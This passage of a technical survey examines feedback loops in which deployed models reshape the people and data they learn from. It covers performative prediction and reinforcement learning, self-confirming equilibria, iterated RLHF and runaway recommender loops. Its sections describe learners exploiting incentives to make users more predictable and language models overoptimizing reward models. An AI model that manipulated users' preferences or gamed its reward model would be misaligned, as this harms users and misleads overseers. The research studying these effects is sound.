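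### Training procedures that exploit the incentive

Ordinary refitting treats the data as fixed, so it doesn't search for models that make people more predictable. Krueger and colleagues point out that an incentive to make people more predictable can exist without a learner acting on it. They tested whether changing the training procedure, but not the objective, could make a learner act on such an incentive.

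The main example was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. This adds an outer loop that selects learners by their results.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them increases the average error at that step but makes the other number less variable at the next step, which reduces later errors. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this, but learners often did under population-based training with a large population.

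The other test was a game in which the learner's reward depends on its current move and its previous one. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by one point. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it should never cooperate. Again, the ordinary learner behaved as intended, while population-based training often produced cooperation.

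Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed this test in three of five runs even without an outer loop, and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The learner chose at random only 10% of the time and otherwise tended to repeat its last move. Its experience therefore consisted mostly of cooperation after earlier cooperation, which had already earned a point, and defection after earlier defection, which had not. Its estimates mixed the effect of each action with the effect of the history that usually preceded it, a problem similar to algorithmic confounding in recommender logs.

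Krueger and colleagues then tried population-based training on the simulated news recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later used, running 20 trials with groups of 20 learners. The recommender's goal was to predict which story a user would click. Users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and they came back more often if the top story interested them. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster, and it changed interests more overall. It caused more change than ordinary training only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, and it caused less change among less accurate learners.

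Some change was certain in the simulation, so the evidence comes from comparing the training methods. That comparison suggests that a company could increase its influence on users by adopting a better tuning method, without changing the stated goal.

To counter this, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners among separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment more predictable, the next learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favors the one that caused the change. Swapping brought both tests close to the intended behavior, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the population was small and selection was frequent. It did not work well in the news simulation, possibly because every learner there increases users' interest in what it shows, so learners inherit users whom others have already changed in similar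 ways.

A company may run a similar outer loop without realizing it. Suppose it refits several preference-dynamics models, trains a policy against each, deploys each policy to different readers, and keeps the model that best predicts the readers its policy served. A model would then have an advantage if its policy made readers more predictable. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this case, but scoring every model on the same logs seems a sensible precaution.

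### From predictions to policies

The models above make a single prediction, but a news app's policy makes a series of choices. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to such policies. Deploying a policy in this framework changes both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A policy is stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment it produces, and optimal if it earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment that policy would produce.

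Whether a change in the reader counts as a performative effect depends on what the designer includes in the reader's state. If the state includes the reader's interest in crime, an ordinary reinforcement learning policy already plans how to change that interest. The performative effect is a further change in how readers respond, for example if a year of lead stories about crime makes them acquire new interests more quickly.

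Mandal and colleagues show how stable and optimal policies can differ, using an example with one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action A with probability *θ*, then A earns ½ − *εθ* and B earns ½ + *εθ*. Always choosing B is stable and earns ½ per step. Choosing A a quarter of the time earns an average of ½ + *ε*/8, because choosing A more often raises B's reward. Retraining would not find this policy, since it treats the current rewards as fixed.

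They prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes enough regularization. The regularizer is *λ*/2 times the sum of *d*(*s*, *a*)², where *d*(*s*, *a*) measures how often the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later steps counting for less. If *S* is the number of states, *g* is the discount factor, and *ε*ᵣ and *ε*ₚ are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions, the theorem requires

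*λ* > 12*S*^(3/2) × (2*ε*ᵣ + 5*Sε*ₚ) / (1 − *g*)⁴.

This condition can require very strong regularization. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed rewards and a transition sensitivity of just 0.01, *λ* must be about 1.9 million. If each reward is at most 1, the total reward can't exceed 10, so the regularizer would far outweigh the reward. Retraining may converge with much less regularization, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

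When the company has only a finite sample of data, Mandal and colleagues also have to assume overlap, because the company observes the changed environment only through the policy it has deployed. Without overlap, the company has the earlier problem of logs that lack the actions whose effects it needs to predict.

#### Gradual change

People rarely adjust to a new policy immediately. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting each round's environment depend on the previous environment as well as the current policy. If readers in the earlier scalar example moved only halfway toward their new mean preference in each round, the second refit would give *θ* = 0.778 instead of 0.889. Smaller updates could make a company think the loop had almost settled when readers were still changing.

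Rank and colleagues compare three retraining schedules. A company can retrain after every round, keep the same policy for several rounds so that the environment has time to adjust, or keep it for several rounds and then retrain on the combined data from those rounds. In their simulations, the last method converged significantly faster than the others.

The theory assumes that if the company keeps the same policy, the environment approaches a limit that doesn't depend on where it started. This rules out permanent changes in people. The assumption fails for the news reader whose interest in crime rises with each crime lead but never falls. If the company switched to a policy without crime leads, that reader's interest would stay at 30% or 60%, depending on the leads they had seen before.

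#### Searching for the optimal policy

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents the first algorithm proved to find an approximately optimal policy in polynomial time, so the work required doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The algorithm makes small changes to the policy, measures how the total reward changes once the environment has responded, and uses the result to decide how to adjust the policy. The proof requires that the environment responds smoothly, that every state is visited often enough, and that regularization is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response to the policy.

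For an app rewarded for clicks, searching for an optimal policy would be a more effective way to find profitable forms of influence than retraining until the policy is stable. Retraining at least doesn't reward the policy for changing how readers respond. An optimal policy is safe only if its objective penalizes the wrong kinds of influence.

### When no single stable model exists

Small changes to a model can cause sudden changes in the decisions based on it. If a school offers extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, a slight change in a prediction near the cutoff can determine whether a student gets help. A news app switches its lead story when one topic's score overtakes another's. With such sudden changes, there may be no stable model for retraining to reach.

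A stable model can be hard to find even if one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once *εβ*/*γ* even slightly exceeds 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid both problems by using a mixture of models. For each prediction, the company picks a model at random from the mixture. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

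Their result, which they first released in February 2026, applies to any "no-regret" algorithm. This kind of algorithm updates its model after each observation, and over time its average loss becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If its total loss after *T* rounds exceeds that fixed model's by *R*, choosing at random among its *T* models is stable to within *R*/*T*, on average over the data. The result assumes nothing about how people respond to the models.

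For example, keeping the old data makes the loop settle in the earlier example with no stable model. Starting from a prediction of 0, refitting to the latest outcome alone gives predictions of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Refitting to all past outcomes instead gives 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.429 and so on, approaching ½. About half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so no fixed prediction would have done much better.

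Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on every model the company has deployed. In another 2026 paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, they study how few deployments a company needs to reach a stable mixture. They motivate the work by calling the usual assumption of weak influence "patently false in practice".

According to these results, a no-regret algorithm converges to a stable mixture whether its models leave people unchanged or change them completely, so reaching a stable mixture is not evidence of how much the models influenced people.

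Mixtures of policies have weaker guarantees. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) calls a mixture globally stable if no other policy would earn more reward in the environments that the mixture produces, and locally stable if no change looks better when weighted by how often the deployed policies reach each situation. Mandal proves that an algorithm can always reach local stability, but constructs an environment in which every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

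Local stability gives little weight to situations that the deployed policies rarely reach. If a news app's policies almost never lead to readers with a strong interest in local politics, a better way of serving those readers gets almost no weight. Global stability would give it full weight when assessing any alternative policy that often leads to such readers.

### What a neural preference-dynamics model breaks

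To apply the theory to an anti-manipulation system's retraining loop, let *θ* be the parameters of the preference-dynamics model. The company trains a policy against that model, and *D*(*θ*) describes the logs the policy produces. The model is stable if it is the best fit to the logs of the policy trained against it. If the model is a neural network, like Carroll and colleagues' transformer, it violates several of the convergence theorem's assumptions.

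The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so there is no positive *γ*. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring the distance between two models' predictions instead of their parameters. This requires a stronger sensitivity assumption, that models with similar predictions produce similar data. The assumption fails if the company compares predictions only on logged situations. Two preference-dynamics models can predict the same logged choices but disagree about the baseline. They would then give different penalties, which would lead to different policies and different data.

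Even with a linear model, the loss can lack the necessary curvature. It is flat in one direction when the logs can't separate persistence from influence, as with the policy *x* = *u*. Adding a regularizer supplies curvature and can make retraining converge, but the stable estimate of influence then reflects the choice of regularizer rather than the readers.

The company's policy training also makes a smooth response unlikely. Suppose a crime lead scores 0.401 on the objective and a politics lead scores 0.400. A tiny change in the estimated baseline could reverse their order, and every similar reader would get a different lead story. A policy that chooses at random, with probabilities that change gradually with the scores, would respond more smoothly.

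Another problem is that the basic theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution of data, regardless of which models people encountered earlier. But preference-dynamics models exist because past recommendations change people. Rank and colleagues allow for gradual change, and Farina and Perdomo allow any dependence on the past. However, Farina and Perdomo's result requires an algorithm with low regret, and the algorithms they give rely on losses that are convex or have similar properties, which neural network losses generally lack.

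Even if a neural model of preference change settles, it can be wrong about the baseline, and further retraining will leave it unchanged. Economists call a similar situation a self-confirming equilibrium, in which a decision maker acts on a partly false model and all the resulting data appear to confirm it.

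## Does retraining correct the model's errors or preserve them?

Whether retraining corrects an error depends on how the error changes the policy and whether the new data contain evidence about the quantity the model got wrong. An error can make the policy avoid an action, make a mistake that the log records, or make a mistake that can't be detected from the log. One company can make all three kinds of error at once.

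### Three errors over four months

Suppose the news app retrains monthly and gives all similar readers the same rotation of lead topics. A topic stays in the rotation if its score is above zero. The score is the number of extra clicks the topic brings per 100 leads, minus the number of complaints per 100 leads, minus twice the topic's influence. Influence is how far a month of such leads raises readers' interest above the baseline trajectory, in percentage points. Readers complain by pressing a button under the story, so the log records complaints directly.

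Celebrity news, accident photos and crime each bring 10 extra clicks. For each topic, the model estimates two numbers, and it has one wrong and correctly sets the other to 1. The table shows the model's value for the wrong number at the start of each month, with the resulting score in brackets.

| Topic and wrong number | Truth | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity news: influence | 1 (7) | 6 (−3) | 6 (−3) | 6 (−3) | 6 (−3) |
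| Accident photos: complaints | 12 (−4) | 2 (6) | 7 (1) | 8.7 (−0.7) | 8.7 (−0.7) |
| Crime: influence | 6 (−3) | 1 (7) | 3.5 (2) | 3.5 (2) | 3.5 (2) |

The model overestimates how much celebrity news changes readers' preferences, so the app never leads with it and never collects the data that would correct the error. Readers miss stories they would have liked, though the app does not manipulate anyone.

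The model predicts two complaints about accident photos, but the app receives 12 in the first month. The company averages this with an equal amount of old data and gets seven, which leaves the score just above zero. After another month the average reaches 8.7 and the app drops the topic. The app then collects no more complaints about accident photos, so further retraining can't correct the estimate, which is still too low.

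When estimates are noisy, this leaves errors that mostly overstate harm, even if the early errors are as likely to be too low as too high. If a harmless topic happens to draw many complaints in its first month, the app drops it and collects no more data that could correct the estimate. If the topic happens to draw few, the app keeps showing it, and the new data moves the estimate toward the truth.

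The model predicts that interest in crime will rise by one point in the first month, all of it due to the leads. Interest rises by six. The refit must divide the five extra points between the leads and a much-discussed trial, but the logs don't contain enough information to determine the right split. If the refit divides them evenly, as gradient descent from the old estimates would, it attributes 3.5 points to the leads and 2.5 to the trial. The forecast is now exactly right, so later refits change nothing, and the app keeps leading with crime although the true score is −3.

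*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) draws a related distinction between two kinds of false belief in economics. Some lead a policymaker to adopt a mistaken policy whose consequences provide evidence against the belief, as with the accident photos. Others can last indefinitely unless the policymaker experiments enough with alternatives, as with celebrity news.

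Correcting the crime error also requires experiments, even though the app uses crime leads every month. The model is wrong about what would happen without those leads, and the app never leaves them out.

### Mixing the policy's data with exploration

Retraining works best when the company controls where the new data come from. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study how to control a system, such as a helicopter, using a learned model that may never be exactly right. A model fitted only once may predict much better performance than the system would actually achieve in situations that the data rarely cover. A policy trained on that model then steers the system into those situations because the predicted performance is good.

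Their method repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy against the current model.
2. Collect half of the new data by running that policy, and half from an exploration distribution, which is a fixed source of situations and actions. For a helicopter, this could be an expert's flights with some random variation added.
3. Add the new data to all the earlier data and refit the model.

The half of the data generated by the policy reveals harms that the model underestimates in the actions the policy takes. Exploration generates the other half, which provides evidence about actions the policy avoids. In the news app, the policy's data would correct the error about accident photos, and exploration could correct the one about celebrity news.

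Ross and Bagnell prove that the best policy found over the rounds satisfies the following bound for any comparison policy *π*′:

cost of best policy ≤ cost of *π*′ + planning error + *c* · *H* · (model error + regret).

Planning error is how far, on average, the trained policy falls short of the best policy for each model. Model error is the average prediction error, over all the data, of the best model of the type in use. Regret is how much greater the prediction error was for the models fitted along the way than for that best model. It shrinks toward zero if the engineer updates the model with a no-regret algorithm. *H* converts prediction errors into costs and equals *g*/(1 − *g*)² times the range of possible costs per step, where *g* is the discount factor.

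*c* measures how well the exploration data cover *π*′. It is the largest ratio between how often *π*′ takes an action in a situation and how often the exploration data contain that combination. If a good policy leads with celebrity news 20% of the time in some situation and the exploration data contain that combination one-tenth as often, *c* is at least 10. If the exploration data never contain it, *c* is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee of matching that policy.

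The bound can be loose even with good coverage. With a discount factor of 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, *H* is 90 and the total cost is at most 10. If *c* is 10 and the model error is 0.001, the last term allows 0.9 of extra cost. If the model error is 0.01, it allows 9, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The theorem is more useful for identifying what retraining requires than for predicting how well retraining will work.

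Fitting the model once gives a weaker bound, because the bound then also depends on how well the original data cover the final policy, and nobody knows this in advance. A model fitted once can have a low training error and still produce a bad policy. If the iterative method keeps failing even though planning works and the exploration covers a good policy, then no model of the chosen type fits the pooled data well. The engineer can see this in the training error and switch to a more flexible type.

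Ross and Bagnell consider an even split between the policy's data and exploration data crucial when no available model fits both. Suppose a model is perfect on the policy's data but has an error of 0.5 on the exploration data. If exploration makes up 1% of the total, the average error is only 0.005, and the refit may well choose this model. With an even split, the average error is 0.25, so the refit is much less likely to choose it.

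Ross and Bagnell tested the iterative method on a simulated helicopter that hovered or flew circles with its nose pointing at the center. They tried three exploration sources and repeated each experiment 20 times. The method eventually performed well with all three sources, even in a hovering test where the controls acted after a delay that the models could not represent, so it did not depend on having a correct model. In each of the two hovering tests, fitting a model to exploration data alone worked well with only one source. An earlier iterative method, which used the expert's flights only in the first round, improved at first and then leveled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of exploration in later rounds.

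### Repeated learning from human feedback

Developers of language models use a similar loop, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes too far, the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so its score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

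Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeating RLHF reduces overoptimisation. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 million. In place of human labelers, they used a fixed "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters, whose preferences counted as the truth. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and a new policy. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and evaluated the policies on 2,000 new instructions.

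The researchers measured how far each policy had moved from the original language model using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. In the first round, policies that moved beyond about 200 units received negative gold scores. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores at such distances, whichever way the researchers combined the preference data.

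Pooling the data from all four rounds worked best, especially at distances of 50 to 200. But the pooled set was four times as large as the newest set. When a mixed sample from all rounds was no larger than the newest set, it did only slightly better, so most of the advantage probably came from the amount of data.

Gains leveled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained under every design. The starting point of each new policy also mattered, because a better reward model does not necessarily undo what a policy learned from a worse one. Restarting from the original language model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four.

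The errors that retraining reduced resemble the one about accident photos. The policy produces an overrated answer, the labeler rates it lower, and the next reward model learns from the correction.

This works because the gold model, which simulates the labeler, never changes. It gives an answer the same score in the fourth round as in the first, whatever the policies produced in between, so old comparisons stay valid and pooling them adds evidence. People whose preferences had changed could judge the same answers differently, and the pooled data would then mix old preferences with new ones. The experiment is good evidence that retraining can improve a model of fixed preferences, but it doesn't test whether retraining can detect a policy's influence on preferences, because the policies can't influence the gold model.

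### A government that confirms its own mistake

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes how a false belief can persist through any amount of experience. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Beliefs about situations that never arise may be false, and repeating the game never reveals the error.

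The economist Thomas Sargent used the idea to explain how a government could keep inflation too high even though it regularly re-estimated its model of the economy. The numbers below come from QuantEcon's online lecture *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, which is based on a chapter of Sargent's 1999 book.

In the true economy,

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation) + noise.

Inflation lowers unemployment only when it surprises the public. The public knows the government's inflation target and expects it, so average unemployment is 5% whatever the target. The government wants to minimize the average of unemployment squared plus inflation squared, so its best target is zero.

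The government's model leaves out expectations and fits a straight line to unemployment and inflation. Inflation misses the target by small random amounts, and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point, so the fitted line has a slope of −1.

Suppose inflation has been close to zero. The government fits the line "unemployment = 5 − inflation" and calculates that the best inflation target is 2.5%. The public comes to expect 2.5%, so unemployment stays at 5%. The new data then fit the line "unemployment = 7.5 − inflation", which makes 3.75% look best. The table follows this process. Each refit uses only the latest data, and the last column leaves out the noise.

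| Round | Fitted line for unemployment | Inflation target | Forecast unemployment | Actual average unemployment | Unemployment² + inflation² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 − inflation | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 7.5 − inflation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 5 | 39.1 |
| 3 | 8.75 − inflation | 4.38 | 4.38 | 5 | 44.1 |
| 4 | 9.38 − inflation | 4.69 | 4.69 | 5 | 47.0 |
| Limit | 10 − inflation | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5 | 50.0 |

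The forecast error halves in every round, but the outcome gets worse. With a target of zero, the last column would be 25. In the limit, the line fits everything the government observes, but it implies that zero inflation would bring 10% unemployment, when the true figure is 5%. The government has no reason to try zero inflation, so it never discovers the mistake.

The fitting method can make the result worse. QuantEcon calculates that, in the same economy, inflation settles at 10% instead of 5% if the government fits an equation that predicts inflation from unemployment and then solves it for unemployment. The government's beliefs again match its data by its own fitting method.

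Old data could help, but only if they come from different policies. If the government weighted the data from all four rounds in the table equally, it would see that unemployment averaged 5% at four different targets. With random misses of the size QuantEcon assumes, the fitted slope would be about −0.11, and the government would cut its target to about 0.6%. If it then kept the target steady for long enough, data from that target would dominate the pool and the slope would drift back toward −1. Ross and Bagnell's method avoids this dilution by collecting new exploration data in every round.

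Sargent, Williams and Zha (2004), in *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, fitted a more elaborate version to monthly US data. In it, the central bank believes that the relationship between inflation and unemployment drifts over time, so it never stops updating. Their estimates attribute the high inflation of the 1970s to shocks that made the bank misjudge this relationship, and the fall in the early 1980s to further updating. Because they chose the bank's assumed beliefs about drift to match its actual inflation decisions, the good fit shows that the explanation is possible but is weak evidence that policymakers reasoned this way.

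### How chance can break the pattern

The government would have to vary its target to discover its mistake, but its model gives it no reason to do so. QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation* calls this an "experimentation trap" and explains how random shocks can end it.

Suppose that for several periods, whenever inflation comes in above target, an unrelated shock by chance raises unemployment by about as much as the surprise inflation lowers it. Unemployment then seems not to depend on inflation, and the fitted slope moves toward zero. The government sees less to gain from inflation and lowers its target. The public comes to expect less inflation, so unemployment stays near 5%, and the government now has real evidence that its target doesn't affect unemployment. This evidence moves the slope even closer to zero, and the government keeps cutting its target until inflation is close to zero.

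The low inflation doesn't last. Once the target is steady again, the small random misses reveal the short-run trade-off, and the government gradually returns to its old belief.

These escapes happen more often when the government discounts old data faster. In QuantEcon's simulations, a government that gave the newest observation a weight of 2% first escaped after an average of 77 periods. With a weight of 0.5%, it took about 405. Over 20,000 periods with a weight of 2%, the target averaged 2.47% and was below 2% about a third of the time.

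QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* compares governments whose models also include past inflation and unemployment. When the government gave the newest observation a weight of 2.5%, inflation was below 2% in 77% of 1,000 periods. When it weighted all observations equally, inflation stayed close to 5%. Part of this contrast comes from the starting beliefs, because the simulation treated the equal-weight government as if it had already seen 5,000 periods of data that confirmed its model, compared with 300 for the other government.

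Discounting old data helped this government, while Wolf and colleagues found that keeping old data helped. The results probably differ because of what the old data contained. Wolf and colleagues' old comparisons came from several policies and were still valid, so they added variety. The government's old data came from a single target and repeated the same misleading confirmation.

### Which case applies to a model of preference change?

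None of these researchers retrained a preference-dynamics model inside an anti-manipulation objective, so what follows is inference from their results.

Retraining should correct errors about what people do under the deployed policy, including how much they click, how often they complain and how much their interest changes in total. If the policy keeps exploring, retraining should also correct errors about actions it would otherwise avoid.

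Correcting an error about influence requires more, because Ross and Bagnell assume that the designer knows the cost of every action in every situation and can observe how the situation changes. With an anti-manipulation penalty, the cost depends on the baseline trajectory, which the company has to estimate with the model it is trying to correct. The company also has to infer preferences from choices rather than observe them directly.

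A company could meet part of this requirement by exploring with the baseline policy, running it on a separate group of readers in every round. If half of the pooled data came from that group, the model's average error on the group could be at most twice its average error overall, so a low overall error would also limit the error in predicting what readers do next under the baseline policy. This would work only if the model could fit both groups, the assumed link between preferences and choices were right, and the readers were comparable to those on the deployed policy. The company also can't return readers to the preferences they had a year ago, whereas an engineer can start each simulated helicopter flight from the same position.

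Retraining is likely to preserve an error about influence if the app treats similar readers alike, the model can attribute a change in interest to a background trend, and the objective penalizes the estimated influence. Like the government, the company then has a model that accurately predicts what happens under its own policy but is wrong about the alternative.

Random variation is less likely to correct the app's model than the government's. The government misses its inflation target by accident in every period, but an app shows exactly the stories its policy selects. If a deterministic policy has dropped celebrity news, the app won't lead with a celebrity story by accident.

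Outside events could supply some variation. In a week with little crime to report, the app would lead with other topics, and if readers' interest stopped rising, that would suggest the crime leads had been causing the rise. A higher estimate of the leads' influence would result in fewer crime leads and more evidence, much like the government's escape. But if the trial ended that same week, the company could not tell whether the trial or the leads had been raising readers' interest.

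## What happens when the loop changes people as well as data?

The news reader's interest in crime stops rising at 60%, but other interests may have no such limit. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a loop in which seeing an item makes a person like it more, and liking it more makes the recommender show it again. The paper calls a loop degenerate if it moves a person's interests arbitrarily far from where they began. People's tastes change in these models, although recommenders can also make people behave alike without changing their tastes.

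### When interests run away

Jiang and colleagues treat interest as a dynamical system, in which each value depends on the one before it. A user's interest in item *a* at step *t* is *μₜ*(*a*), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. An item can be a single story or a whole category. The distance between the user's current and starting interests, ‖*μₜ* − *μ*₀‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes across all items.

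Interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

lim sup ‖*μₜ* − *μ*₀‖ = ∞.

They then pass every distance sooner or later, but may come back in between. They are strongly degenerate if, with probability 1,

lim ‖*μₜ* − *μ*₀‖ = ∞,

so that they pass every distance and eventually stay beyond it. On a scale with limits, such as the chance of a click, the equivalent is getting arbitrarily close to one end.

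To separate the user from the recommender, the paper's two main theorems suppose that the system keeps showing a single item. Each showing changes the user's interest by a random amount *f*, whose distribution depends on the current interest *μ*. The first theorem guarantees weak degeneracy if that distribution varies continuously around zero and there is some level *μ*° such that

*P*(*f* > 0) > 0 whenever *μ* ≥ *μ*°, and *P*(*f* < 0) > 0 whenever *μ* ≤ *μ*°.

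Interest above the level always has some chance of rising, and interest below it always has some chance of falling. So from anywhere within a given band of values, the chance that a run of outward steps carries interest out of the band has a minimum above zero. If the user's interactions continue indefinitely, interest eventually leaves the band.

The second theorem guarantees strong degeneracy if, in addition, no single step is larger than some constant and the average step points outward at the extremes:

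E[*f*] > *ε* when *μ* is large enough, and E[*f*] < −*ε* when *μ* is low enough.

When interest is far enough out, this steady push outweighs the noise. Each time interest gets that far, it has more than a 50% chance of never coming back, so eventually it stays out permanently.

Weak degeneracy is a milder condition than its name suggests. Take the earlier news reader, whose interest follows *u*(*t*+1) = 0.9·*u*(*t*) + noise, with normally distributed noise. This reader's interest always tends to fall back toward zero, yet it satisfies the first theorem because a large enough shock can always push it further out. It will eventually pass any level, though the wait becomes enormous for high levels. Only strong degeneracy describes interests that grow without limit and don't fall back.

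Jiang and colleagues also analyze a version without noise, *μₜ*₊₁ = (1 + *k*)·*μₜ* + *d*. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −*d*/*k*. If *k* is positive, interest grows exponentially when it starts above −*d*/*k*, falls without limit when it starts below, and stays put when it starts exactly there. For the news reader, 1 + *k* is the sum of persistence (0.7) and influence (0.2), so interest fades. If influence were above 0.3, the sum would exceed 1, and the same reader's interest would grow or fall without limit under the policy *x* = *u* but still fade without it.

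A policy that shows more of a topic as a user's interest in it grows can determine whether that user's interests degenerate, as well as how fast. This qualifies the paper's conclusion that users' internal dynamics determine whether their interests degenerate and the recommender can only change the speed. That conclusion comes from a model in which the system either shows an item or doesn't.

### Five recommenders and their speeds

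In the paper's simulation, a recommender shows one user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*μ*)), where *μ* is the user's interest in that item. A click changes this interest by *δ*, and ignoring the item changes it by −*δ*. Each item has its own *δ* between −0.01 and 0.01. The table ranks five recommenders by ‖*μₜ* − *μ*₀‖/*t*, averaged over 30 runs.

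| Recommender | How it picks the five items | Speed of degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Highest true *δ* | Fastest |
| Oracle | Highest true current interest | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Highest click rates, each drawn at random from its current beliefs about the item | Third |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Highest estimated click rate plus a bonus for items it has seldom shown | Fourth |
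| Random | At random | Slowest |

Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed both its choices and the user's top interests to about five strongly reinforced items. The random recommender showed each item about once every 20 steps, so it changed all of the user's interests slowly.

In the simulation, interest diverges only for items with a positive *δ*, about half of them, although Jiang and colleagues write that their second theorem makes it diverge for every item. With a negative *δ*, a click lowers interest, so liking an item leads to liking it less and interest keeps returning toward zero. The ranking doesn't depend on this point, but the simulation therefore contains many interests that no recommender could drive to an extreme.

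The oracle's place in the ranking matters most to a company that hopes to fix its loop with better predictions. The oracle has a perfect model of the user's current interests and always shows the items the user currently likes best. Items whose appeal grows fastest with exposure tend to rise to the top of its list, and from then on it shows them at every step. Adding a little noise to the oracle's estimates sped up degeneration, because the oracle then sometimes showed fast-growing items from outside the original top five. More noise slowed degeneration again.

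None of the five recommenders had an anti-manipulation objective, so the result doesn't show that accuracy is harmful in general. An accurate model of preference change could equally make a penalty on manipulation more effective. But retraining the model to predict interest better will not slow the loop if the policy still optimizes for whatever people currently like best. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes an earlier one-user model by Rossi and colleagues with the same incentive. In that model, recommendations made the user's opinions more extreme, which raised engagement.

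### New items and lost interests

One remedy is to limit how often a person sees any one item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. If an app shows five stories per step, each at most 20 times in total, it needs at least one new story every four steps. In general, the pool of items must grow at least in proportion to time, or the app will eventually exceed any fixed limit on repeats.

Jiang and colleagues tested pools of items that stayed fixed, grew with the square root of time, or grew in proportion to time. With the slower growth, degeneration stopped under the random recommender and nearly stopped under UCB, while Thompson sampling needed the faster growth. Degeneration continued at every growth rate under the two oracles because they kept recommending the same items, so new items help only if the recommender shows them.

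The remedy also assumes that interest in one item has no effect on interest in another. A news app gets new crime stories every day. But if each story raises interest in crime as a whole, the relevant item is the topic, and few apps could keep adding new topics.

People can also lose interest by themselves. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, extend the model in two ways. Unbiased random noise in a user's interests doesn't stop the loop. Occasional "restarts", in which an interest drops back toward its original level, do limit it. If a restart happens with probability *q* at each step and leaves a share *s* of the accumulated change, the average gain in interest stays below

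*δ* × (1/((1 − *s*)·*q*) − 1),

where *δ* is now the average size of a step. With *δ* = 0.005 and complete restarts once every 100 steps, the bound is about 0.5. A user who began with even odds of clicking would then click about 62% of the time. With restarts once every 1,000 steps, the bound is 5 and the chance of a click can exceed 99%. How far a loop can go therefore depends on how quickly people recover, and Khritankov and Pilkevich leave that rate to be estimated from real behavior.

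### Retraining a generator on what people pick

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues) studies a platform that generates items itself instead of recommending ones that others made, so the supply of content changes along with people's preferences.

In each round, users see *K* outputs from the current model and pick one. A vector *φ*(*x*) of length 1 describes the features of output *x*, and a vector *w* describes what users want. The probability of picking *x* is proportional to exp(*τ* *w*·*φ*(*x*)), where *τ* sets how consistently users follow their preferences. The share of output *x* in the next model is

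*pₜ*₊₁(*x*) = (1 − *η*)·*p*ref(*x*) + *η*·*pₜ*(*x*)·*Hₜ*(*x*).

Here *p*ref is a fixed set of outside "reference" data, *η* is the share of training data that users picked from the model's own outputs, and *Hₜ*(*x*) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower the share of *x*. When *K* is very large, *Hₜ*(*x*) is exp(*τ* *wₜ*·*φ*(*x*)) divided by its average over all outputs. Preferences then drift toward the average features of the new model's outputs:

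*wₜ*₊₁ = (1 − *β*)·*wₜ* + *β*·(average of *φ*(*x*) under *pₜ*₊₁).

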